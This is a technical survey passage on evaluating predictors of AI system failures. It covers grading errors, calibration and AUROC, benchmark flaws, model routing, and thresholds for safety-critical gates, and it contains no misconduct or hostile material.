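Grading errors can also raise a score. Suppose one language model both predicts whether a system will succeed and grades its answers. The system gets 900 of 1,000 questions right. The model gives high confidence to all 900 right answers and to 50 of the wrong ones, because it makes the same mistake as the system on those 50 questions. It gives low confidence to the other 50. The true AUROC is 0.75. When the model grades the answers, it marks the 50 high-confidence wrong answers as right, so every recorded success has high confidence, every recorded failure has low confidence, and the measured AUROC is 1. A gate that accepts the high-confidence answers appears to make no errors, but 5.3% of the answers it accepts are wrong.

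Santilli and colleagues show that this kind of distortion occurs whenever the same property of an answer, such as its length, affects both the confidence score and the grading errors. The probability a model assigns to its whole answer falls with every added word, and some automatic graders, which count the words an answer shares with a short reference answer, also penalize long answers.

One study tested eight confidence scores with seven graders, using four small language models and four sets of questions. Changing only the grader changed how the confidence scores ranked. Answer length, used on its own as a confidence score, was competitive under graders that compare words or text embeddings but came last under graders based on language models. Four people each labeled the same 450 answers, and the language-model graders agreed with them most closely.

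Santilli and colleagues therefore recommend using language models as graders, after checking them against human labels on each new task. They warn against using the same model as grader and predictor, although they expect this to have a limited effect because good graders make few errors. That expectation is less reassuring for a very accurate system, because even a few grading errors can outnumber its real failures.

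Researchers can also make a confidence score look better, deliberately or not, through their choice of grader. Ielanskyi and colleagues used the average over many language-model graders as their reference, then looked for the grader that most favored each score. A score based on the least likely word in an answer ranked among the top three in 12.5% of the tests under the reference and in 50% under its most favorable grader. For a score based on the answer's length, the share rose from 31% to 56%. A ranking that holds under only one grader is therefore weak evidence that one score is better than another.

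### Flawed tasks in τ-bench

A fixed rule for success doesn't guarantee correct grades. Checking the final state of τ-bench's database requires no judgment, but Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 airline tasks that had faults such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions.

They also compared their results on all 50 tasks with those on the 26 sound ones. Accuracy rose considerably without the flawed tasks, and predictability improved for almost all the agents. Calibration improved most. They explain that an agent looks overconfident if it confidently solves a task whose answer key is wrong.

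This explanation is probably right, but the comparison doesn't isolate it, because dropping tasks changes the mix of tasks as well as the quality of the labels. If the remaining tasks are easier, the rise in accuracy alone could make a highly confident agent look better calibrated, as on GAIA. Correcting the answer keys and rescoring the same runs on the same tasks would separate the two effects.

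Consistency did not improve reliably, which fits the idea of faulty answer keys. An agent that solves a task with a faulty key the same way every time is marked wrong every time, so it looks consistent.

### Auditing the grades

The simplest remedy for a noisy grader is to grade more than once. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that when a single language model did the grading, the AUROC could vary with the choice of grader by a standard deviation of 0.04. Averaging the AUROCs calculated separately under four varied graders roughly halved that variation, and using more than ten graders helped little. Averaging can't remove a mistake that all the graders share, and most of the grader setups in the study used models from the Llama 3 family.

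Disagreement among the graders also shows which questions need checking. Ielanskyi and colleagues inspected the 15 trivia questions with the most disagreement and found obvious faults in most of them. For a question about which Canadian-born actor had appeared in a certain film, the accepted answers included several names for the Scottish county of Sutherland. Another question was about who became prime minister of Canada "last year" but didn't give the year.

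Evaluators should check a random sample of recorded successes as well as the surprising failures. Checking only the surprising failures can find correct answers that the grader marked wrong, but never wrong answers that it marked correct, so the corrections can only improve the predictor's score.

Such a sample can also correct an average. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends having people grade some of the same outputs to estimate the grader's sensitivity (the share of right answers it passes) and specificity (the share of wrong answers it fails). The true accuracy is then

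(pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the example of random flips, this gives (0.86 + 0.95 − 1)/0.90 = 0.90, the correct value. The paper also recommends confidence intervals, which most such evaluations omit. In a test reported in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), the intervals around uncorrected results never contained the true value when the grader was substantially biased. Intervals from corrected methods contained it about as often as their stated confidence level implies.

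These corrections assume that the grader's error rates are the same for every set of outputs. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that this assumption may fail when the same grader assesses two different models. It can also fail within one model's outputs. The grader that shared the predictor's beliefs passes every right answer and fails half of the wrong ones, so the formula correctly puts overall accuracy at 90%. But the grader passes all of the high-confidence answers, so applying the overall rates to them gives an accuracy of 100%, when the true figure is 94.7%. An operator who needs a gate's error rate should therefore audit a random sample of the outputs that the gate accepts.

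People make grading errors too. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* shows how to allow for them if the error rates are known and if, for a given true outcome, the person's errors are independent of the grader's. The second condition won't always hold, because the person and the grader may both misread the same ambiguous question.

### Reporting the ceiling with the score

Once evaluators have estimated both kinds of noise, they can publish the score an ideal predictor would have achieved on the same test. In the example with q at 0.9 and 0.5, flipping 5% of the grades at random raises the Brier floor from 0.17 to 0.185. The highest achievable skill falls from 0.19 to 0.15, and the highest achievable AUROC from 0.74 to 0.71. An AUROC of 0.70 would therefore be close to the best possible on that test, but well below it on a test with a ceiling of 0.95.

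## Choosing an AI system by how predictable its failures are

An operator choosing between AI systems has to decide how much accuracy to give up for more predictable failures. A system that fails more often can be the better choice if a gate catches most of its failures before they happen.

### The argument for predictable failures

A less accurate system may do less damage overall than a more accurate one that fails at random, if three conditions hold for the less accurate system: a person or program can tell in advance which inputs it will fail on, they can then keep it away from those inputs, and doing so is better than letting it fail.

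Pacchiardi and colleagues' example of a self-driving car that misses pedestrians at night meets all three. The driver can see that it is dark and take the wheel, and driving for an hour is a minor inconvenience compared with hitting someone.

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar point about office work. In its economic model, the value of an AI tool depends on both its average quality and whether users can find the tasks it does reliably. Rabanser and colleagues go further. Drawing on aviation and nuclear engineering, they prefer a system that fails in expected ways to one that fails rarely but unpredictably. That is too strong as a general rule, because the choice also depends on how rare the unpredictable failures are and how hard it is to avoid the expected ones.

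PredictaBoard illustrates the trade-off with two question-answering systems. One has an accuracy of 0.66, and its predictor has a Brier score of 0.132. The other has an accuracy of 0.50, but its predictor has a Brier score of 0.029. The second system and its predictor have higher coverage at error tolerances of 1%, 5% and 10%.

The accuracies and Brier scores alone don't guarantee that result, so an operator who cares about coverage has to measure it directly. A predictor that gave 0.64 to every success of the first system and 0.36 to every failure would also have a Brier score of about 0.13, but it would rank every success above every failure. A gate could then accept 66% of the inputs without error, while the second system can't exceed 56% coverage even at a tolerance of 10%.

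### When the measures disagree

Suppose system A succeeds on 90% of inputs and nobody can foresee its failures, so its predictor always outputs 0.9. System B succeeds on 65% of inputs, and its predictor outputs 1 for every success and 0 for every failure.

| Measure | System A | System B | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 65% | A |
| AUGRC | 0.050 | 0.061 | A |
| AURC (ties broken at random) | 0.10 | 0.07 | B |
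| Coverage at 10% tolerance | 100% | 65% | A |
| Coverage at 5% tolerance | 0% | 65% | B |

(B's coverage is 65% because all its failures have the same prediction, so a threshold accepts all of them or none. A gate that could let in a few would reach 68% at a tolerance of 5% and 72% at 10%.)

AURC and AUGRC rank A and B differently because the two systems' risk-coverage curves cross. A's selective risk is 10% at every coverage. B's is zero up to 65% coverage and then climbs to 35% at full coverage, passing A's at 72%. AUGRC gives more weight than AURC to high coverages, where A is better.

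Costs give a clearer answer. Let a rejection cost 1 and an accepted failure cost L, and take 1,000 inputs. Accepting everything from A costs 100L. B's gate rejects 350 inputs and makes no errors, so it costs 350 whatever L is. A is therefore cheaper when L is below 3.5, and B is cheaper above that. (When L exceeds 10, A's operator does better to reject everything, at a cost of 1,000.)

The break-even value of L is the ratio of the two error rates, 0.35/0.10 = 3.5. If A's error rate fell to 1%, B would be the better choice only if L exceeded 35. The case for choosing the predictable system therefore weakens as the unpredictable one becomes more accurate, unless each failure also does more damage.

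### Scoring the system and its predictor together

Predictability alone is not enough to choose a system, because a system that always fails is perfectly predictable. A predictor that always outputs 0 gets a perfect Brier score of 0 on it. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore rank pairs of a language model and a predictor by measures that depend on both the model's performance and the predictor's. The system that always fails then ranks last, with zero coverage at any tolerance below 100%.

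The Brier score has this weakness because it measures only regret, which excludes the loss from rejections that even a perfect gate must make. In the example, it favors B, which scores 0 to A's 0.09. Adding the excluded loss and averaging over the same range of thresholds gives a total of 0.095 for A and 0.175 for B, in units of L. That average favors A because half of its weight falls on values of L below 2.

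Rabanser and colleagues' overall reliability score combines consistency, robustness and predictability (measured by the Brier score), and deliberately leaves out accuracy. An agent that failed every task and always reported zero confidence would get full marks for predictability and for consistency of outcomes. The paper avoids this problem by plotting reliability against accuracy, but an operator couldn't choose between agents using the reliability score alone.

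### A better predictor can reverse the choice

Calling A's failures unpredictable means only that the predictors tried so far have not predicted them well. Pacchiardi and colleagues write that how predictable a language model is depends on how good its predictors are, and that failures that look random may turn out to follow a pattern.

Suppose both AI systems stay the same, but someone builds a new predictor for A that flags 90 of A's 100 failures and 90 of its 900 successes. The gate now accepts 820 inputs, and A fails on ten of them, an error rate of 1.2%. At L = 10, A's cost falls from 1,000 to 280, less than B's 350. A also has higher coverage than B at a tolerance of 5%.

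B's advantage is also fragile, because B has so many failures to catch. If its predictor misses one failure in ten, the gate accepts 35 failures along with the 650 successes. The error rate is then 5.1%, so B's coverage at a tolerance of 5% drops from 65% to zero. The cost at L = 10 rises to 665. With the same miss rate, A's predictor would let through only ten failures. So a less accurate system needs a better predictor to reach the same error rate.

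The choice also depends on the operator's inputs. The car that fails at night suits someone who drives during the day, but a night-shift worker would have to take over on nearly every trip. If B succeeded on only 30% of an operator's inputs while A's accuracy stayed at 90%, the break-even value of L would double from 3.5 to 7.

### When rejection is costly or impossible

Predicting a failure is useful only if someone can handle the input another way. An operator who must accept every input will see A fail on 10% of them and B fail on 35%, however good B's predictor is.

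Limited review capacity has a similar effect. Suppose reviewers can take only 200 of the 1,000 inputs. With B, they take 200 of the 350 flagged failures, and the system fails on the other 150. With A, they take 200 inputs at random, which removes 20 failures and leaves 80. B lets through fewer failures than A only if reviewers can take at least 28% of the inputs.

Reviewers make mistakes as well. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, include this in a model of a person who can accept a classifier's recommendation or solve the problem alone. A correct decision earns 1, a wrong one loses β, and solving the problem alone costs λ in effort. If the person is right with probability a, accepting is worthwhile when the classifier's confidence is at least

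a − λ/(1 + β).

When a = 1, this is Chow's rule with L = (1 + β)/λ. A less accurate person should accept more recommendations, because they are more likely to make a mistake when they solve the problem themselves.

The study then trained classifiers to maximize the user's expected payoff instead of accuracy, on two synthetic datasets and four real ones about credit, reoffending and hospital deaths. On one synthetic dataset, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 85.8% to 69.3%, but the user's actual average payoff rose from 0.593 to 0.654. The classifier had become more accurate on the inputs where the user relied on it and less accurate on the rest.

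On the real data, however, the actual payoff fell in all eight tests, which covered two kinds of classifier and four datasets, even though the expected payoff rose in six. The measure of expected payoff is probably part of the reason. When the user accepts the classifier's answer, the measure rises linearly with the probability the classifier gives to the right answer, so it rewards overconfidence, as absolute error does. With β = 1, raising that probability from 0.9 to 1 raises the measure from 0.8 to 1 without changing any decision.

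The researchers also searched exhaustively for the linear classifier with the highest actual payoff, using only two features from each dataset. On new data from the four real sources, this changed the payoff by between −0.016 and +0.007. The study, in which all users were simulated, shows that the most accurate classifier isn't always the best one for its user, but it doesn't show that the difference is large in practice.

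### People as predictors

Many people who use AI systems have only their own judgment to predict when those systems will fail. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested what kinds of failure people can learn to expect. Paid online workers watched objects on a simulated assembly line while an AI assistant called Marvin advised them on whether each was defective. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice, lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice, and earned nothing for pressing a "compute" button instead. They could not judge the objects themselves, so they could make money only by learning when Marvin failed.

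For example, when Marvin failed on all small circles and nothing else, workers gradually learned to stop trusting it on those objects. They earned less when it took two such rules to describe the failures, or when the objects had more features. In the hardest condition, Marvin failed on 85% of the objects that fit the rule and 15% of the others, and the share of workers who chose correctly stayed close to half and hardly improved over time.

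The payoffs might explain part of that last result. With a 15% failure rate outside the rule, accepting Marvin's advice there earned only 1 cent on average instead of 4, so there was much less to gain from learning the rule. Each condition also had only 25 workers, and the analysis dropped the lowest-scoring quarter. The broader finding is still useful for choosing a system, because a person may need failures to follow a simple rule in order to predict them, even though software might be able to predict failures that depend on many features at once.

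Language models' failures rarely follow simple rules. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) explains how this can make a more capable model worse for its user. In the paper's example, one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user might correctly limit the first model to arithmetic but trust the second with all three subjects. If the subjects are equally common, the first model makes no errors on the questions it receives, while the second gets a third of its questions wrong but answers twice as many correctly. By cost, the second model is therefore the worse choice only if L is above 2.

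They collected 18,972 judgments on questions from 79 tasks to measure such expectations. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and could then revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, participants did not revise it. The researchers trained BERT, a small language model, on these judgments and used its estimates of people's beliefs to score eight language models.

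The score is higher when people trust the model on questions it gets right and doubt it on questions it gets wrong. For a user who requires at least 50% confidence, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models, 0.569. At 99%, GPT-4 had the worst score, 0.379, and the much weaker Alpaca 7B had the best, 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that people become overconfident in the most capable models, which leads to worse results when mistakes have serious consequences.

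The 99% figures don't support the second part of that conclusion. At that level, a failed question counts 99 times as much as a correct one, and the score is divided by the total weight. The score is therefore close to people's average doubt about the questions a model fails, however few it fails. GPT-4's score means people were slightly more likely to trust it on the questions it failed, but GPT-4 gets almost no credit for failing fewer questions. Comparing error rates on the questions people would choose might well favor GPT-4.

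Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) found in *Human Learning about AI* that participants wrongly expected ChatGPT 3.5 to do worse on school mathematics problems that are hard for people. Its success on 414 of these problems was unrelated to how hard people found them. Participants' estimates of its success fell with difficulty about half as steeply as their estimates for another person.

Experience did not fully correct this. In a second experiment, participants assigned each of 60 problems to either a person or the AI, then saw whether their choice had succeeded. The AI was right on 66% of both easy and hard problems, while people were right on 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones. The best policy was therefore to use the AI only for the hard problems. When the AI had a name and a humanlike manner, 55% of participants settled on this policy and 34% chose the AI for everything. When the experimenters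 presented it as a "black box", the figures were 73% and 15%. Each group had fewer than 60 people, and Dreyfuss and Raux had selected the problems to make overuse likely.

People may also abandon a good system because its mistakes look strange. The same researchers showed parents useless answers from a parenting chatbot. When the answers were far from the question's topic, 39% of the parents asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% when the answers were closer but equally useless. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) confirmed that people use an AI tool less after they see it make more errors. It suggests that their reaction depends on whether the errors match their expectations and how sure they are of what the tool can do.

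### Evidence from newer models

Most of these human studies used models that are several generations old. Pacchiardi and colleagues also cite an online challenge by Nicholas Carlini, in which people did only slightly better than chance at predicting GPT-4's answers. Those results may not apply to current systems, which fail on different tasks.

Expert judgment did better in *SciPredict* (2026), which asked language models to predict the outcomes of scientific experiments. The models were more accurate on questions that human experts rated as easier and more feasible to predict. The models' own confidence did not separate their right predictions from their wrong ones. The expert result is compatible with the earlier studies, because rating a question in one's own field is a different task from guessing a chatbot's abilities after seeing a few answers.

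Lugoloobi and colleagues found that a language model's activations contain an estimate of difficulty that is specific to the model and differs systematically from human judgments. A probe that reads those activations can therefore predict a system's failures fairly well even when its users can't. Someone comparing two systems should test each with the predictor that will be used in practice, whether that is a program or a person.

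*Beyond Accuracy* describes earlier work in which Bansal and colleagues found that replacing an AI system with a more accurate one could make the person and the AI perform worse together. This could happen if the new system failed on inputs where people had learned to trust the old one.

The trade-off between accuracy and predictability also arises with recent models, including the agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested on GAIA. The most accurate agent had a much lower AUROC than the best-calibrated one, but their AUGRCs were 0.0925 and 0.0928, a difference far smaller than the sampling error. The best-calibrated agent was nearly 11 points less accurate, but its better ranking almost exactly made up for this.

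Which agent is better depends on what share of the results the operator accepts. If the operator accepts everything, the more accurate agent makes fewer errors, but the other agent must make fewer at some lower coverage because the areas under their curves are nearly equal. The published scores don't show where the curves cross, and the AUROCs may be too low because of how the paper treats ties. Since the agents rated finished work, this comparison can help an operator decide which results to accept, but not which tasks to assign.

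## What routing and safety-critical use each need from a predictor

A router has to identify which of several AI systems is most likely to succeed on an input. A safety-critical gate usually serves one system and has to avoid accepting inputs on which that system will fail. A predictor can do well at one task and badly at the other, and AUROC doesn't reliably measure performance on either.

### The gain available from routing

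Let p_m(x) be the probability that system m succeeds on input x. If price doesn't matter, the most that a router can gain over the best single system is

gain = mean of max_m p_m(x) − max_m [mean of p_m(x)].

The first term is the accuracy of a router that always picks the system with the highest chance of success. The gain is zero if one system is at least as good as the others on every input.

Suppose two models each succeed on 90% of easy inputs and 30% of hard ones, and easy and hard inputs are equally common. Predictors that can tell easy inputs from hard ones have an AUROC of 0.81 for each model, but routing between the models gains nothing because both have the same chance of success on every input. Now suppose inputs are split equally between types X and Y. Model 1 succeeds on 80% of X and 60% of Y, and model 2 succeeds on 60% of X and 80% of Y. Predictors that can tell X from Y have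 an AUROC of only 0.62 for each model, but sending X to model 1 and Y to model 2 raises accuracy from 70% to 80%.

Many papers instead report the oracle gap, which is the share of inputs on which at least one system succeeded minus the accuracy of the best single system. It can be much larger than the gain because it includes successes that nobody could have predicted. If the first two models succeed independently, at least one is right on 99% of easy inputs and 51% of hard ones. The oracle gap is then 15 points, although no router could gain anything. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) proves that the gain always lies between zero and the oracle gap.

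The difference can be large. Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026), in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, compared five versions of one vision-language model that differed only in their random seed. Sampling noise reproduced 0.096 of an estimated oracle gap of 0.113. When *VidRouteBench* (2026), a benchmark for video generators, picked the best option for each prompt on one run and scored it on another, 47% of the gap remained. This check is worth doing before building a router, since it takes only a second run of each system.

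### Predictions on a common scale

AUROC compares one system's predictions on different inputs, whereas a router compares different systems' predictions on the same input. Suppose we multiply every prediction for model 2 in the second example by 0.7, so that 0.6 and 0.8 become 0.42 and 0.56. Model 2's AUROC is still 0.62, but model 1's predictions are now higher on both types, so the router sends everything to model 1 and the gain from routing disappears.

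Scale matters less for a router that uses only one score, such as the probability that a cheap model will be good enough. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) points out that rescaling this score doesn't change any routes if the operator adjusts the threshold to match. Calibration alone doesn't help such a router. In the paper's example, a cheap model is right on 90% of requests and an expensive one on 99%, and the router can't tell the requests apart. Even with perfect calibration, the router has to send 88.9% of the traffic to the expensive model to reach 98% accuracy.

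*LLM Router* reports AUROC, Brier score and routed accuracy for six routers on a pool of 11 large models. Routed accuracy here ignores price.

| Router | Mean AUROC | Mean Brier score | Routed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint network, using activations | 0.856 | 0.151 | 76.1% |
| Joint network, using text | 0.804 | 0.176 | 73.5% |
| Separate predictor for each model | 0.800 | 0.187 | 68.0% |
| Matrix factorization | 0.794 | 0.178 | 72.3% |
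| Nearest neighbours | 0.789 | 0.181 | 71.0% |
| Graph-based router | 0.787 | 0.184 | 69.8% |

The separate predictors rank third by AUROC but last by routed accuracy. The Brier score ranks all six routers in the same order as routed accuracy, probably because it penalizes predictions that are too high for one model and too low for another. Six routers on one pool are not much evidence, though, and the Brier score also penalizes errors that can't affect a route. If the predictions for every model were 0.1 too high, the router would make the same choices.

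*The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure that fits the task better. For each input, it pairs every model that succeeded with every model that failed. Concordance is the share of these pairs in which the successful model had the higher prediction, counting ties as half. In the example with types X and Y, concordance is 0.73 before the rescaling and 0.50 after it, assuming independent outcomes. Concordance needs a baseline. If one model succeeds on 90% of all inputs and another on 50%, always preferring the first gives a concordance of 0.90 but no gain over using that model for every input.

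Recalibrating each system's predictions on held-out data can put them on a common scale but can't add information. *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing* (2026) tested routing by confidence among language-model agents that discuss a problem. For one model on mathematics, recalibration lowered ECE from 0.278 to 0.008. In two tests with Gemma models, however, choosing the most confident agent was 5.6 and 11.2 points less accurate than choosing at random.

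### Prices and regret

To include prices, we replace p_m(x) in the formula for the gain with p_m(x) − λc_m, the value that the routing rule gives each system. Prices can create a gain even if one model is never less accurate than the other. Suppose easy and hard inputs are equally common, a cheap model succeeds on 90% of easy inputs and 30% of hard ones, an expensive model succeeds on 90% and 80%, and the extra cost is worth 20 points of accuracy. Net of that cost, the expensive model is worth 0.70 on easy inputs and 0.60 on hard ones. Routing easy inputs to the cheap model and hard inputs to the expensive one gives an average value of 0.75, compared with 0.65 for the expensive model alone and 0.60 for the cheap one.

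Regret is the value of the best choice for an input minus the value of the router's choice. A router's actual gain is the available gain minus its mean regret. In the rescaling example, regret is zero on type X and 0.20 on type Y. The mean regret of 0.10 equals the available gain, so the actual gain is zero.

Prediction errors cause regret only if they change the choice. If every prediction is within 0.05 of the true probability and the costs are known, regret on any input is at most 0.10, because at worst the prediction for the chosen system is 0.05 too high and the prediction for the best system is 0.05 too low. Measuring regret against true probabilities requires several runs per input. With one run, regret is measured against the luckiest outcome, so it has the same fault as the oracle gap.

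With two models, the rule becomes a threshold much like Chow's. *R2V Agent* (2026) derives it for a small model that can hand over steps of its work to a large one. The small model should hand over a step if its probability of needing help is at least the extra cost of the large model divided by the loss from going without help.

### Cost-quality curves

An operator who hasn't chosen λ can look at the whole trade-off between quality and cost. *RouterBench* (Hu, Bieker et al., 2024) introduced the standard way to do this. It plots a router's average quality against its average cost for many values of λ. Choosing at random between two settings can reach any point on the line between them, so it joins the best points with straight lines and discards any point below those lines. The router's score is the average height of the resulting curve over a range of costs. The baseline is the same curve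 drawn from single models, which represents choosing among them at random.

The benchmark's models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, are now outdated, but later results were similar. On standard tests, two simple routers matched the best model at similar or lower cost but did not significantly beat random mixing. They clearly beat it on 800 real queries to a search company, where only some models had web access. The routers detected cues such as "2024" and sent time-sensitive questions to the models that could search.

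The curve's average height depends on how the cost axis is drawn. *RouterBench* uses cost, while *LLM Router* uses one divided by cost. If the most expensive model costs 100 times as much as the cheapest, settings that cost up to twice the minimum fill about 1% of the first axis and half of the second. The two scores can therefore favor different routers. Someone with a fixed budget should compare the curves at that budget instead.

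### What newer router benchmarks find

RouterArena, a more recent benchmark, also scores latency, robustness and how often a router makes the optimal choice, according to *VL-RouterBench* (2025), which extended router testing to models that take images.

*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected about 400,000 results from 33 models on 21 datasets. It reports two measures for each router: the highest accuracy it reaches relative to the best single model, and the most money it saves without falling below that model's accuracy. Compared with GPT-5, the best routers gained up to 4% in accuracy or saved up to 31.7% of the cost. Several routers never beat GPT-5, and the commercial router OpenRouter was 24.7% less accurate. For both measures, as defined, a router's setting is chosen after its scores are known, which favors routers with many settings. Avengers-Pro, the router with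 the best overall trade-off between accuracy and cost, had 101 settings.

Lu and colleagues compared 21 routers on five benchmarks, ignoring price. The top five were within 0.22 points of each other on average, and a nearest-neighbour method was always among the top two. Increasing the training data from 23,000 to 302,000 questions, using a larger text encoder and fine-tuning it raised accuracy by an average of only 1.24 points.

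Even the best configurations were 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle. The researchers tested whether this gap was noise by sampling ten answers per question on one benchmark and counting a model as correct if most of its answers were. About 93% of the gap remained. But this test treats a model that is right 60% of the time as always right, so it doesn't show how much of the gap a router could close.

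The oracle's accuracy is also hard to trust because it includes lucky guesses. Shihab and colleagues ran eight small open models on four benchmarks. On MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, the best model got 60.7% right, and at least one model was right on 91.3%. If eight models guessed independently, at least one would be right 90% of the time. The best router recovered 7.5% to 14.4% of the oracle gap, depending on the benchmark. When the researchers allowed for having picked the best of eleven policies, the results were compatible with no gain.

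Much of the gain from routing may come from recognizing the type of task. Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, gave 294 questions of seven types, in three languages, to 14 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Lee ran everything twice with identical settings, and 5.37% of the results changed. When a model counted as correct only if it was right both times, the best single model failed on 29 questions that some other model got right. Assigning one model to each task type solved 21 of these, and choosing by language as well solved two more. The fixed assignment of models that Lee adopted answered 262 questions correctly for $3.33, compared with 245 for $7.69 with the best single model.

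Lee chose the table and scored it on the same questions, so its advantage is probably overstated. The questions for each task type also came from a single dataset. Still, a table like this takes so little compute that every learned router should have to beat it on new questions.

Routing may help more if the pool includes different settings of the same model. *VidRouteBench* found that the text of a prompt partly predicted which video option would do best on it, but the same method found almost nothing to predict among twelve closed models on RewardBench. The paper's explanation is that a cheap setting is good enough for some prompts but not others, a difference that doesn't arise when each model has only one setting.

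### Failures with high predictions

Pacchiardi and colleagues describe *RouterBench*'s combination of quality and cost as a tool for low-risk use. If a single failure can do serious harm, a good average score gives little assurance, and the most important inputs are those where the system failed despite the highest predicted chances of success.

Suppose a system has 900 successes and 100 failures. Predictor A ranks 10 failures above every success and the other 90 below every success. Predictor B ranks all 100 failures below 90% of the successes and above the other 10%.

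| Measure | Predictor A | Predictor B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| AUGRC | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| AURC | 0.060 | 0.015 |
| Coverage at 1% tolerance | 0% | At least 81% |
| Coverage at 2% tolerance | At least 91% | At most 83% |

A gate that uses predictor A has an error rate of at least 1.1%, which it reaches when it accepts all 900 successes along with the ten failures. Raising the threshold from there increases the error rate, and the strictest gates accept only failures. At a tolerance of 2%, though, A is the better predictor. AUROC and AUGRC don't distinguish the two predictors. AURC does, but it doesn't show that their order reverses between tolerances of 1% and 2%.

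An evaluator should therefore measure coverage at the tolerance the application requires and read the highest-ranked failures one by one. Some will be grading errors, like the faulty questions in PredictaBoard. Others may share a cause that a simple rule could block.

### Answers that are consistently wrong

Failures can reach the top of the ranking when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Semantic entropy, a popular measure of uncertainty, is calculated by sampling several answers to a question, grouping those that mean the same thing and measuring how spread out the answers are across the groups. If all the answers agree, the entropy is zero, whether they are right or wrong.

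For Qwen3 4B on trivia questions, many right and wrong answers had entropies near zero. If 18% of the zero-entropy answers were wrong, for example, even the strictest gate, which accepts only those answers, would have an error rate of 18%.

The researchers also trained an activation probe to predict success from the question. The probe gave different scores to answers whose entropy was zero, and it often scored the wrong ones as riskier. The table shows AUROC on the trivia questions.

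| Model | Semantic entropy | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 |

Neither method was always better, and their scores were moderately correlated (0.34 to 0.54). Combining the two in a small logistic regression usually improved both AUROC and excess AURC, on trivia and on two sets of medical questions. The clearest benefit was for Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, where the combined scores got the error rate below 15% without rejecting nearly everything, which the methods based on entropy alone could not do.

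Phillips and colleagues also measured target calibration error. They used separate data to set a threshold for each target error rate between 5% and 30%, then averaged the absolute differences between the targets and the error rates on the test set. The combined score usually did better on this measure too, although adding the probe to semantic entropy did not reliably help on the hardest medical set. Target calibration error suits a safety-critical gate better than ECE does, because it is based on the error rates the operator would get. But it penalizes an error rate 3 points below the target as much as one 3 points above it. Only error rates above the target are a safety problem, so an evaluator should report those separately.

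The study covers small models and short answers, so it doesn't show how often larger models are consistently wrong, or whether a probe would detect those errors. But entropy would miss them at any model size, because no score based on agreement between a model's answers can detect a mistake the model makes every time.

### Severity

A success predictor usually treats a misspelled name and a wrong drug dose as the same outcome, v = 0. If the operator knows how much harm each error would do, a gate can use a separate threshold for each kind of input.

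Selective risk counts all failures equally, however harmful they are. Two gates that each accept nine failures among 900 outputs have the same selective risk, even if one accepts misspelled names and the other accepts wrong doses. If an evaluator can estimate the harm of each failure, the average harm per accepted output is a better score. The evaluator can also define v = 0 to mean only a severe failure and train a second predictor for that outcome. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that their framework would work with safety scores in place of correctness.

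Severe failures are usually rare, so an ordinary test set may contain very few. Evaluators can add dangerous cases to estimate what share of severe failures the gate catches. But they can't use that set to estimate the error rate in deployment, because they chose how common the dangerous cases are.

### Shifted inputs and groups of users

A change of inputs can affect ranking and calibration differently. *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (Paganelli, Civelli et al., 2026) reports tests of activation probes for eight configurations of open models, using 3,000 English mathematics problems and their translations into nine other languages. Probes trained only on English still ranked successes above failures reasonably well in the other languages, but their probabilities were less accurate. Training on all ten languages, with the same total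 number of examples, lowered ECE by 38% to 69%.

A gate's operator could adapt to the change by setting a new threshold from a sample of marked inputs in each language, but only because the ranking held up. Translating the same problems is a fairly mild change. Coverage in PredictaBoard fell sharply on unfamiliar kinds of question, so a safety-critical test should include inputs that differ from the training data in the ways the operator expects in use.

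For routing, the probes trained on all ten languages gave a 0.7% higher success rate than always using the strongest configuration, at a 13.0% lower estimated cost. A router with badly scaled predictions for one language could send that language's speakers to a weak model without much effect on the overall average. Shihab and colleagues recommend checking whether a router that saves money sends some groups to weaker models disproportionately often. A gate needs a similar check of each group's coverage and error rate.

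### Scores for each use

The main score should match the decision. The supporting checks catch problems that the main score can miss. The scores in the last column can look good even if the predictor is useless for that decision.

| Use | Main score | Supporting checks | Misleading scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing between systems | Gain over the best single system and over random mixing at the same cost | Regret from repeated runs, concordance, a fixed model per task type, results per group | AUROC for each system, oracle gap from one run |
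| Gate with known costs | Total cost or net benefit at the actual cost ratio | Calibration near the threshold, cost of accepting or rejecting everything | Accuracy, AUROC |
| Gate with a range of plausible costs | Bounded Brier score | Decision curve over that range | Ordinary Brier score |
| Safety-critical gate | Coverage at the required tolerance, with a threshold certified on separate data | Highest-ranked failures, average harm, shifted inputs, results per group | AUROC, AUGRC, ECE, average accuracy |
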